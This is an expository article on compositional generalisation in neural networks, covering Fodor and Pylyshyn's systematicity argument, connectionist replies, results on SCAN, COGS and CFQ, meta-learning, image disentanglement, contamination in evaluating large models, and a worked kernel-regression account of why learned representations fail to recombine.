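# Combinatorial generalisation in neural networks and the case for language-like abstractions

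## What combinatorial generalisation is

Combinatorial generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly. Someone who has seen green grass and red apples, but never red grass, still knows what "red grass" means and could pick out a picture of it. Machine-learning researchers also call this ability compositional generalisation.

Researchers have long disputed whether neural networks generalise combinatorially. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are right. Usually nobody writes in a rule that colours and objects are separate, so if a network treats them separately, it learned to do so in training. Some researchers, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, think the structure of natural language offers a clue to which parts are worth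 learning.

### Few values, many combinations

Suppose an object has five attributes (say, colour, shape, size, material and position) and each can take ten values. There are then 10⁵ = 100,000 possible objects. Ten objects are enough to show every value once, if the first has value 1 for every attribute, the second has value 2, and so on. A learner that has seen these ten has seen every attribute value but only 0.01% of the possible objects. A sixth attribute would raise the number of possible objects to a million, and ten examples would still be enough to show every value.

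Ten objects can include every value of all five attributes without showing what each value contributes. If the only red object is also the only cube, the data don't show whether "red" names a colour or a shape. The number of examples needed to learn this depends on how the attributes combine. Suppose the learner has to predict a price that is the sum of five amounts, one for each attribute. It can then work out the prices of all 100,000 objects from 1 + 5 × 9 = 46 examples, which are one starting object and 45 others that each change one attribute to one of its nine other values. If every combination can have its own price, the learner needs to see all 100,000 objects.

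Systematicity is the form of combinatorial generalisation in which a learner handles new combinations of known parts in known roles. A learner that has met "Bob ate pizza" and "Alice ran home" should understand "Bob ran home". Productivity is the form in which a learner handles structures longer or deeper than any in its training, as a child does when following "This is the house that Jack built", which adds a clause with each verse.

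Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) explained systematicity by comparing native speakers with tourists who rely on a phrase book. A tourist can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like that. The paper used pairs of sentences in which two noun phrases swap places, such as "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". These pairs fit the definition above as long as the learner has met each noun phrase in each position somewhere.

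### Why training data cannot settle the matter

Ordinary learning theory does offer a guarantee about new examples. If a learner does well on enough examples drawn at random from some distribution P, and its space of possible solutions isn't too rich, it will very probably do well on further examples from P. What the guarantee bounds is the average error under P:

R(h) = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × loss(h, x)

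Here h is the function the network has learned, and loss(h, x) measures its error on input x. If P(red grass) = 0, the term for red grass is zero whatever h outputs for it. A network that recognises red grass and a network that labels it an apple can therefore have the same R, and further examples from P will never distinguish them.

It matters that the probability is zero and not just small. A combination missing from a sample by chance still counts in the sum, so the guarantee covers it. Red grass has zero probability because the photographs are of real lawns, which aren't red.

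When several solutions fit the training data equally well, which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others. This bias can come from the network's architecture, the training procedure, or earlier learning on other data. It can also be wrong. For example, a bias towards treating colour words as independent of the nouns after them gives the right meaning for "red grass" but not for "white wine", because white wine isn't literally white.

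*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) retells an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans about a toy language. The language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on), which make a hundred sentences such as Fa and Gb. One speaker knows the meanings of the twenty words and a rule for joining them. Another has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Both interpret all hundred sentences identically. But if they then learn the sentence Fz, which contains a new name, z, the speaker who knows the rule immediately understands Gz and Hz as well, while the speaker who memorised the sentences has learned only Fz.

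### How a network represents parts

A network represents an object as a list of numbers, the activity levels of its units. In a distributed representation, the whole pattern stands for the object, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many objects. A factor of variation is a property of the data, such as colour or shape, that can change while others stay fixed. A representation is disentangled when a simple transformation, such as a weighted sum of the activities, recovers each factor. The same transformation then recovers colour for both grass and apples. A conjunctive feature makes this harder because it responds to one particular combination, such as red with apple, and so carries no information about red grass.

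Disentangling doesn't help much when a scene contains more than one object. A red square beside a blue circle activates "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", and so does a blue square beside a red circle. Distinguishing these scenes requires binding, which means recording which value fills which role or belongs to which object.

Fodor and Pylyshyn worked through this problem for sentences. If a network represents "John loves Mary" with three features: John-as-agent, loves, and Mary-as-patient (the patient is whoever is on the receiving end), then the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally uses the same six features as the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Finer features, such as agent-of-loving-Mary, would separate the two beliefs, but the network would then need about as many features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate by George Miller that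 English has roughly as many twenty-word sentences as the universe has had seconds. The finer features are also conjunctive, so the learner would again have to memorise whole combinations.

### Compositional semantics

A semantics is a rule that assigns a meaning to every well-formed expression of a language. It is compositional when the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of the parts and how they are joined. Write m(x) for the meaning of x, and let f be a way of joining two expressions, such as putting an adjective in front of a noun. The principle of compositionality then requires an operation F on meanings such that, for every a and b that f can join,

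m(f(a, b)) = F(m(a), m(b))

Suppose a world contains four things: (1) a patch of green grass, (2) a red apple, (3) a green apple, and (4) a patch of grass painted red. Let the meaning of a word be the set of things it is true of, and let F be overlap. Then m(red) = {2, 4} and m(grass) = {1, 4}, so m(red grass) = {2, 4} ∩ {1, 4} = {4}. A learner that picked up the two word meanings and the overlap rule from other phrases gets this answer without having seen "red grass".

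Andreas (2020), in the lecture *Fodor & Pylyshyn 1998 Lake & Baroni 2018*, does the same computation for "red cat" and then tries it on "fake gun", where it fails. The overlap would contain things that are both fake and guns, but a fake gun is not a gun. One can fix this by treating "fake" as an operation that turns the set of guns into the set of imitation guns, but this gives up the simple overlap rule. Idioms are a worse problem, because nothing about kicking or buckets leads to the idea of dying. Fodor and Pylyshyn treat "kick the bucket" as an exception to the rule that "brown cow" exemplifies.

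The equation is also weaker than it looks, because it doesn't require F to be a simple rule. F can be as short as "take the overlap", but it can also be a table with one entry for each pair of meanings, which doesn't cover any pair left out of it. Evans's speaker could write the memorised list as such a table and satisfy the principle. A learner needs an F simple enough to learn from a few cases and uniform enough to hold for the rest.

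The principle is often named after the logician Gottlob Frege, but Russin and colleagues point out that Frege never stated it and that Rudolf Carnap was the first philosopher to do so. They also distinguish two readings of it. The first is a claim about what meanings depend on. The case against neural networks relies on the second, a psychological claim that people work out what a new sentence means by combining the meanings of its parts.

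### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In the 1980s connectionism, the use of neural networks as models of the mind, was spreading fast. Fodor and Pylyshyn set it against what they called Classical models, in which thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, much as in a conventional computer. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Thought is systematic. You don't find people who can think that John loves the girl but can't think that the girl loves John.
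2. That is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it. If a mind were a list of unrelated thoughts, any entry could be missing.
3. The explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts, and that each part brings the same meaning to both. Mental representations therefore have a combinatorial syntax and a compositional semantics.
4. Mental processes are sensitive to this structure. A mind that infers P from "P and Q" does it by detaching a part, so it can do the same whatever P and Q happen to be.
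5. In a connectionist network the things that carry meaning are nodes (units or groups of units), and the only basic relation between nodes is that activity in one affects activity in another. The node for "A and B" does not contain the node for "A". A network can have a node for one of the John-and-girl thoughts and lack the other.
6. Connectionism as a theory of thinking therefore leaves systematicity unexplained. An engineer can wire up a network so that it runs a symbol system, but then the symbol system is the theory of thinking and the network merely implements it.

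The argument is built on systematicity, although productivity would support the same conclusion, because a critic can refuse to accept that human understanding is unbounded. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had done so, pointing to sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. The argument from systematicity needs only short sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn also extended it to animals, on weaker grounds. They thought it absurd that an animal could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but be unable to learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square. They admitted that this was an empirical question and that they were betting on the answer.

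Step 3 most needs scrutiny. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* classes arguments of this kind as inferences to the best explanation, which are only as strong as the search for rivals. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that there didn't seem to be any other explanations.

### The language of thought and spoken language

Steps 3 and 4 together amount to the language of thought hypothesis, which Fodor had been defending since the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* defines it as the view that thinking takes place in a mental language, physically realised in the brain, whose expressions have a combinatorial syntax and semantics.

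Nobody speaks the language of thought, and an animal could have such a language without having speech. It also has to be more regular than English. If "and" in English worked as it does in logic, "The flag is red, white and blue" would entail "The flag is blue", which it doesn't. From such cases Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that either English is not the language of thought or the link between form and meaning in thought is much subtler than in standard logics. Compositionality is part of what they mean by a Classical system, but they left open how compositional English is.

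Russin and colleagues note that Fodor thought the structure of spoken language reflects the structure of thought. On that view, speech is evidence of a structure that thought already has, and Fodor's argument gives no reason to expect that learning English would make an unsystematic mind systematic.

### The connectionist reply

The best-known reply came from Paul Smolensky, who rejected step 5 and built networks whose distributed representations do have parts. Give every filler (John, Mary) a vector and every role (agent, patient) another. Multiply each entry of a filler's vector by each entry of its role's vector, an operation written ⊗, and add up the results. Leaving out the verb,

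v(John loves Mary) = John ⊗ agent + Mary ⊗ patient

If the role vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying v by the agent vector gives exactly the vector for John. "Mary loves John" uses the same four vectors but produces a different sum, so the representation preserves who fills which role.

Connectionists denied that this is just a symbol system running on a network, because its syntax is not "concatenative", a term Aydede reports in *Language of Thought*. A written sentence contains the word "John", whereas no stretch of v can be cut out and labelled John. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, was not persuaded, and described Smolensky's vectors as encoding Classical trees, the branching structures that linguists draw for sentences. Under either description, the construction refutes the claim that a distributed pattern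 can't have usable parts. But a designer chose its roles, so it gives no reason to think that an ordinary network would learn anything similar.

Other critics challenged the argument's logic. According to Russin and colleagues, David Chalmers objected that it proves too much. Everyone agrees that a network can implement a symbol system, but such a network would still have the features criticised in step 5. Robert Hadley objected that a Classical system can have gaps too. Andreas gives the example of a grammar with separate classes of noun phrases for the positions before and after the verb. It can produce "the cat sat on the mat" but not "the mat sat on the cat". English needs a similar distinction, since "the cat sat on itself" is grammatical and "itself sat on the cat" is not.

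Fodor and Pylyshyn had already given a partial answer. They wrote that a theory has to name a mechanism that makes minds systematic, and that it isn't enough for systematic networks to be possible. That is fair, but if symbol systems can have gaps too, Classical theories also need to name such a mechanism. Andreas's conclusion that systematicity is a property of a parameterisation, and not just of a class of models, seems right. Experiments can then test whether a particular network is systematic after particular training, rather than whether networks in general are. *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) tested a network that translated simple commands into actions, and found that it handled some new combinations of familiar words but failed on others.

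## Tests of recombination and how networks have scored

Loula and colleagues took their commands from SCAN, a set of 20,910 navigation commands that Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. SCAN became the model for many later tests.

### SCAN

The task is to translate each command into a sequence of actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
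| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |

The verbs "walk", "run" and "look" work just like "jump". The whole set uses 13 words and six actions, and a short list of rules generates every translation. Writing T(x) for the translation of x, three of the rules are

T(x twice) = T(x) T(x)

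T(x and y) = T(x) T(y)

T(x after y) = T(y) T(x)

This is a compositional semantics in the sense defined earlier, with actions as the meanings.

To test recombination with such a set, a researcher picks some combinations, moves every command that contains them into a test set, and trains the network on the rest. Every word and construction in the test set must also appear in training. A random split of the same commands serves as the control. If a network does well on the random split but badly on the other, it has trouble with the new combinations rather than with the commands in general.

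Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of a recurrent network that reads a command one word at a time and then outputs the actions one at a time. The version that did best overall translated 99.7% of the test commands correctly when trained on a random 80% of the commands, and about 93% when trained on only 4%.

In the "jump" split, the training set contains the bare command "jump" along with every command for the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run around left". The test set contains every other command with "jump" in it. The same network got 0.08% right, and the best of the 180 versions got 1.2%. With "turn left" in place of "jump", it got 90.0%. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that the action LTURN also occurs in the translations of other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP occurs only in the translation of "jump". Even the network that got 90.0% had odd gaps. For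 example, it could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

Lake and Baroni accepted that a single bare example of "jump" might be too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. With eight of them, the score was still only 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%.

Loula and colleagues avoided the objection by recombining only well-practised words. When the training set lacked "jump around right" but included "around right" with other verbs, such as "walk around right", the network scored 98.4%. When it lacked "around right" with any verb, the score fell to 2.5%, although the network had seen "jump around left" and "walk right" many times. Adding examples with just one verb, such as "look around right", raised the score on "jump around right" to nearly 100%. The network could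 apply a pattern it had seen to another verb, but it couldn't work out the pattern from "around" and "right".

SCAN also has a length split, which tests productivity. The training set contains the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions, and the test set contains the other 3,920, which need 24 to 48. The network that did best overall got 13.8% right, and almost all its successes were on commands that needed only slightly more than 22 actions. Some of its errors came from stopping too early, but when Lake and Baroni forced it to produce the right number of actions, it still got only 23.6% right.

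High scores on SCAN would be harder to interpret than these low ones. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a reply to Lake and Baroni, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

### COGS and CFQ

SCAN covers a tiny part of English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built a test with a wider range of sentences, in which the network has to translate each sentence into a logical formula. "A cat smiled" becomes

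cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

which means that x₁ is a cat and x₂ is an event of smiling whose agent is x₁. The training set has 24,155 examples with 21 kinds of gap, and the test set has 1,000 sentences for each kind.

In 18 of the 21 cases the gap is lexical, meaning that a known word appears in a known construction where the network has never seen it. For example, the training set contains "A hedgehog ate the cake" but never uses "hedgehog" as an object, and the test set contains "The baby liked the hedgehog". The other three cases are structural. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training but as subjects in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". In the other two, clauses or phrases are nested up to two levels deep in training and three to twelve levels deep in the test.

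Kim and Linzen trained two kinds of recurrent network and a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. All of them scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences and 16–35% on sentences testing gaps in the training data. On the structural cases they scored zero or close to it. Making the transformer five times larger didn't help. Scores improved when the training data had 100 examples of each new word instead of one, but this remedy applies only to lexical gaps.

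Some of the failures on COGS may have come from its notation. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the logical formulas that strongly affect scores, and argues that COGS is therefore a doubtful measure of whether a network can work out meanings. Kim and Linzen had checked one such detail, the numbering of the variables. Only 0.5% of the errors on deeply nested sentences had the right structure with the wrong numbers, while in 90.3% the network ended its output too early.

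COGS also doesn't test for overgeneralisation, which speakers have to learn to avoid. English allows both "Jane shipped the cake to John" and "Jane shipped John the cake", but not "Emma donated the museum the book". Kim and Linzen included only cases where the generalisation is correct, so a network that overgeneralised wouldn't lose any points.

SCAN and COGS both depend on a researcher's choice of what to leave out of training. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), Keysers, Schärli and colleagues proposed a way to automate this choice and used it to build CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions, mostly about films, which the network translates into database queries. In their terms, a question's atoms are the rules that generate it, and its compounds are the ways those rules combine. If "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" are in the training set,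 "Who produced Inception?" has familiar atoms in a new compound.

The method looks for a split in which the atoms are about equally common in training and test while the compounds differ as much as possible. If item k makes up a share pₖ of the training set and qₖ of the test set, the divergence between the two is

D = 1 − sum over k of pₖ^α × qₖ^(1−α)

The sum is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when the two sets have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. Suppose a compound makes up half the test set but only 1% of the training set. With α = 0.1 it adds 0.34 to the sum, not far below the 0.5 it would add if it made up half of both sets, whereas with α = 0.5 it would add only 0.07. The smaller exponent therefore makes the sum depend mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all, rather than on how often.

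On random splits of CFQ, the three networks that Keysers and colleagues tested scored 97–99%. On the splits with the greatest compound divergence (about 0.7, with atom divergence at most 0.02), they scored 15–19%. Scores were 1–6% on SCAN splits made the same way. Across the CFQ splits, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for only 11–22%. Networks also do worse on long sequences, so this is good evidence that the difficulty came from new combinations rather than length. But a divergence of 0.7 leaves some overlap, so some CFQ test compounds may appear in training, whereas the combinations tested in COGS never do.

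### Training on invented grammars

These low scores all come from networks trained on one fixed dataset, in which "jump" always means JUMP. Lake and Baroni changed the training instead of the architecture in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Nature, 2023). Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. Each task has up to 14 worked examples and 10 new instructions. Because word meanings change between tasks, memorising them doesn't help, and the network has to work them out from the examples and combine them.

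After 100,000 such tasks, Lake and Baroni froze the network's weights and gave it a grammar that they had kept out of training. They gave the same grammar to 25 people. In one version of the vocabulary, "dax", "wif" and "lug" stand for red, green and blue circles, and three other words work as functions:

- "dax fep" means RED RED RED
- "wif blicket dax" means GREEN RED GREEN
- "dax kiki lug" means BLUE RED

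"Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. People gave the correct answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. When the output had to be longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

The closeness of these numbers is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni, who wanted to model human behaviour, put typical human errors into the training answers at about the rate people made them. The network from their most successful training run is better evidence of systematicity, because it got every item right when it gave its most probable answer instead of a random sample.

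Lake and Baroni then adapted the method to SCAN and COGS by shuffling the meanings of words of the same type. The error rate on the "jump" split fell from 99.27% with ordinary training to 0.22%, and on the "around right" split from 51.13% to 0.04%. On the lexical cases of COGS it fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. But the network got everything wrong on SCAN's length split and on the three structural cases of COGS. The shuffling also supplies the information missing from the original "jump" test, namely that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk".

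The main objection to this work is that the training makes the test tasks too similar to those the network has already practised. Each training example is a whole task with its own grammar, so learning theory's ordinary guarantee covers a new grammar from the same family. Lake and Baroni themselves say that the method works when a new task resembles the training tasks, and that it won't by itself let a standard network handle unfamiliar kinds of task. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt and Wüst (2025) conclude that such networks succeed, if at all, only under a very narrow definition of meta-learning, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge therefore stands. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) reports that a network fails on a combination even though it has practised both parts. The paper argues that practising the combination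 too would add one more known structure without giving the network the ability to derive it.

The objection seems right about how far the result reaches, but the result still shows that an ordinary transformer can be systematic over a family of grammars without built-in symbols, which many readers of Fodor and Pylyshyn would have doubted. People don't start from nothing either. Lake and Baroni point out that children get better at learning words as they grow, and that people spend years learning mathematics and logic. But the method has no way to get beyond the family of tasks that a designer has chosen.

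### Where the three tests stand

Specialised methods have now solved much of SCAN, COGS and CFQ. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), many reach near-perfect accuracy, but they rely either on extra training data or on drastic architectural changes that nobody has shown to work at scale. For example, the model in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) was trained on random grammars and scored 99.6% on SCAN, with nearly as high a score on every split, including length. But it receives a specification of the grammar, so it has to apply the rules without having to discover them.

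*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) is a better guide to general-purpose models. Fu and Liu further trained two language models, Qwen-2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion), on each test, either to imitate the correct answers or to earn rewards. They compared an all-or-nothing reward for exactly correct answers with one that gave partial credit for the right parts and the right structure. The last column gives the range across both models and all the training methods.

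| Test | First networks | Meta-learning, 2023 | Fu and Liu, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.08% | 99.8% | not tested |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 90.0% | not tested | 69–79% |
| SCAN, length | 13.8% | 0% | 12–23% |
| COGS | 16–35% | 99.1% lexical, 0% structural | 81–84% |
| CFQ, greatest divergence | 15–19% | not tested | 79–84% |

Scores on the length test have barely changed since 2017, even though these models had already learned from enormous amounts of text. Training with rewards raised Llama's score from 11.9% to 18.5% when the reward was all-or-nothing and to 23.4% when it gave partial credit, but most of the gain came on commands only a little longer than those in training.

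The overall COGS scores of 81–84% probably reflect a big advance on familiar constructions, but they are compatible with no progress on new structures. COGS has 18 lexical cases and three structural ones, so a model that solved all the lexical cases and none of the structural ones would score 86%. The clearest gain is on CFQ, where scores rose more than fourfold.

Both models are far smaller than the leading ones, so these scores don't measure what the best models of 2026 can do. Both also learned to produce the answer directly, whereas prompting a large model to split a SCAN command into steps is a form of reasoning in words.

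### Recombining parts of images

Researchers have run similar tests on pictures. A network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from the list. The training set leaves out some combinations of properties, and the network is then tested on reconstructing images with those combinations. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) describes two standard image sets for such tests. dSprites has 737,280 images, one for every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 × 32 positions. 3DShapes has 480,000 images of an object in a room, which vary in floor colour, wall colour, and the object's colour, size, shape and angle.

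In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) found that disentangled representations were not sufficient for the harder kinds of generalisation. These representations store factors such as shape and colour separately, so one might expect a network that has them to draw a known shape in a known colour even if it has never seen the two together. The result was the same when Montero and colleagues gave the network perfectly disentangled values directly. Since the factors were already separate in that version, the network must have failed at turning them into a picture.

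Other results are more favourable. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020), networks produced the expected images for unseen combinations such as the smallest object at the largest viewing angle. Sizes and angles vary gradually, so the training data may have included images very similar to the missing ones. That would make the task easier than, say, drawing a heart at rotations the network has only seen on squares and ellipses.

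More recent work has tested object-centric networks, which represent each object in a scene separately. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tested one such network, Slot Attention, after leaving out half the colours for one shape in 3DShapes and half the rotations for the heart in dSprites. With a new training set, the network could even reconstruct shapes it had never seen, which goes beyond recombination. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) tested networks with questions about pictures instead of reconstruction. Object-centric networks did better on the harder combinations, and also when data or computing power was limited. On the easier combinations, networks without separate objects could match them, and sometimes beat them, but usually only with large and varied training data and a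 larger network to answer the questions. So for easier combinations, object-centric design seems to reduce the data and computation needed more than it adds a new ability.

### Large models and the contamination problem

All these tests require the researcher to know what the network was trained on. When a model is trained on most of the web, nobody outside the developer knows this. *COGITAO* (2025), which introduces visual reasoning tasks with controlled training sets, explains that a proper held-out test of leading models is impossible for this reason. It instead tests them with five examples in the prompt, which doesn't control for what they learned before.

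Contamination can happen in two ways. First, the test itself may be in the training data. Lake and Baroni put SCAN on a public website with all its answers, and Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, think the training text probably covers much of what SCAN and COGS contain. Second, even if the training data doesn't include the test, it may contain the same combinations in other material. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this combination leakage. For example, photographs of lawns may not include red grass, but some text on the web surely mentions it. Deleting copies of the test from the training data removes only the first problem.

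One way around this is to stop hiding combinations. Xu and colleagues showed models every example of a small task and asked them to write a program that reproduces it. The input is a string of four letters, each with two possible values, and the output is a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each letter controls four cells. A program that uses this structure needs a table with 40 entries, while one that lists all 16 cases separately needs 320. The first scores 100 and the second 0, with deductions for errors.

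OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 when each letter controlled one row of the grid, but only 0.7 when each letter controlled four cells at random positions. No model scored above 10 on the random layout. o3-mini's programs for that layout were almost free of errors, but they had tables of about 318 entries, so the model had in effect listed the cases one by one, like the speaker in Evans's example who memorises a hundred sentences. A test of the outputs alone would have given it nearly full marks. The random layout is just as compositional as the rows, but people would probably find it harder too. The 11 models in the experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may well do better.

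Dhar and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary language: which conclusions follow from an adjective and a noun. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. They used older models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and found that neither larger models nor models trained to follow instructions did consistently better. On one test, a Llama 2 model's score fell from 78 to 18 out of 100 after instruction training. The training more likely changed how the model responds to such prompts than removed most of its grasp of adjectives, especially as Dhar and colleagues found information about the right answers inside the models throughout.

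Systems in everyday use do better. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, write that a gap between networks and people remains but is "smaller than ever before". This judgement carries some weight because Lake helped to create SCAN. Their examples of what networks can produce include a proof, written as a Shakespearean poem, that there are infinitely many primes, and a picture of a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. They also cite a study of GPT-2, an early language model, in which about 67% of the sentences it wrote had a syntactic structure found in no sentence in its training data. Such a count requires access to the training data, but where it is possible it gives direct evidence on whether a model is copying.

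Griffiths and colleagues list three remaining weaknesses in how models handle images: attaching properties to the right objects, combining many attributes at once, and producing rare combinations. One would expect the last two if training data still matters a great deal, because the web may contain most pairs of attributes but can't contain most combinations of five or six. Models and people did about equally well, though, at checking whether a picture matches a description.

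Contamination can raise scores but seldom lowers them, so failures are easier to interpret than successes. If Fu and Liu's models had already been trained on SCAN, their 12–23% on the length split is even stronger evidence that they failed to generalise. To make successes easier to interpret, Griffiths and colleagues recommend tasks unlike anything in the training data, such as invented languages and puzzles about transforming grids. But a new task can still closely resemble an old one in structure. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* argues that accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a network is systematic, and that researchers also need evidence about the grammar it has learned.

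## Why learned representations fail to recombine

A low score on SCAN or COGS doesn't show what went wrong inside the network. One cause appears even in a four-cell problem, which is small enough to solve by hand.

### Three cells and a fourth

Suppose a learner has to predict a number for each combination of two colours and two shapes, and the training data cover three of the four combinations:

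| | circle | square |
|---|---|---|
| green | 0 | 1 |
| red | 1 | ? |

If red adds 1 and square adds 1, the red square should get 2.

Kernel regression is a simple learning method that compares a new input x with each training input and adds up the results:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + a₃K(x, x₃)

K measures how similar two inputs are, and training finds the weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ that make f correct on the training inputs. Let K be 1 for each value that two objects share, plus c if they share both. An object then has similarity 2 + c to itself, 1 to an object with which it shares only colour or only shape, and 0 to an object with which it shares neither. The three training cells (green circle, green square, red circle) give three equations:

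(2 + c)a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0

a₁ + (2 + c)a₂ = 1

a₁ + (2 + c)a₃ = 1

The red square has similarity 1 to the green square, 1 to the red circle and 0 to the green circle, so the prediction for it is a₂ + a₃. Solving the equations gives

f(red square) = 2(2 + c) / ((2 + c)² − 2)

At c = 0 this is 4/2 = 2, which matches the additive rule. At c = 1 it is 6/7, less than the target for either neighbour, and at c = 10 it is about 0.17.

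The number c is the strength of the conjunctive features. This regression is equivalent to giving the learner one feature for each of the four values and, if c is above zero, another for each of the four combinations. Among all the weightings that fit the data, the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. With c = 1, the additive solution puts a weight of 1 on "red" and 1 on "square", so its sum of squares is 2. Another solution has a sum of squares of 0.86. It puts 3/7 on "red", 3/7 on "square" and 1/7 on each of "green" and "circle", and makes up the rest with weights on the three combinations the learner has seen. The green square, for example, gets 1/7 + 3/7 from its parts and 3/7 from the feature for green squares, which makes 1.

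The red square gets only 3/7 + 3/7 from its colour and shape features, because the feature for red squares was never active in training and its weight is still zero. The learner has good features for colour and shape at every value of c. The extrapolation goes wrong only because the conjunctive features took some of the weight that should have gone to colour and shape.

A learner without conjunctive features doesn't always recombine correctly. Suppose the true rule is XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 if exactly one of "red" and "square" applies and 0 otherwise. The three training cells have the same values as under the additive rule, but the right answer for the red square is now 0, and the additive learner still predicts 2. It can't fit XOR even when trained on all four cells, because any additive rule gives the two diagonals of the table the same total, whereas under XOR the totals are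 0 and 2. A learner with conjunctive features can memorise all four cells, but it can't work out the fourth from the other three. With a very large c, its prediction for the fourth approaches 0, but only because it predicts something near 0 for every combination it hasn't seen.

### What kernel models can extrapolate

The example is a special case of a theory that *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) develops for kernel models. These models matter because very wide networks behave much like them. The features of such a network hardly change during training, and it mostly learns how to weight them.

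Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, as it does above. They prove that the model's output is then always a sum of values, one for each component or combination of components that the input has in common with some training example. For an input with two components, z₁ and z₂, this means

- f = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂) if the pair occurred in training
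- f = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) if it didn't.

The pairwise term f₁₂ lets the model memorise any training set. This term is missing for a new pair, so the model's prediction is additive regardless of what the task requires.

A model that scores pairs by adding one value per item can generalise on some tasks but not on others that look similar. If it learns that A ranks above B and B above C, it can infer that A ranks above C, because it can give each item a value for its rank and compare the values by a weighted sum. But if it learns that A is equivalent to B and B to C, it can't infer that A is equivalent to C. With two classes of items, "equivalent" means that both items are in the same class. This is XOR with the answers reversed, which no sum of one value per item can express.

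When an input has three components, a model can also use pairs of components it has seen in training. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, the input has a context and two features, and the context determines which feature gives the answer. If training includes every pairing of a context with a feature value, the model can learn a value for each pairing, and the learned values are enough to handle new combinations of the two features.

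That a correct solution exists doesn't mean that training finds it, and Lippl and Stachenfeld identify two ways in which it goes wrong. They call the first a memorisation leak, and it is what happened to the red square. They derive its size for tasks in which the model adds two hidden numbers. The training set contains every pair in which at least one number belongs to a chosen group of p numbers, and both the group and the full set of numbers average zero. On new pairs the model then predicts the right sum multiplied by a constant factor. Written in terms of the c used above, the factor is

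m = p / (p + c)

In one of their examples, the numbers run from −4 to 4, training includes only pairs that contain a 0 (so p = 1), and c is 0.5. The factor is then 2/3, so the model predicts 4.67 for 4 + 3, even though it fits every training pair exactly. The error shrinks as training coverage increases. At c = 1, for example, the factor rises from 0.5 when p = 1 to 0.9 when p = 9.

The strength of the conjunctive features depends on the network's design. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that in a network with random weights and ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), the full conjunction dominates the other features as the number of layers grows without limit, so the network effectively becomes a look-up table.

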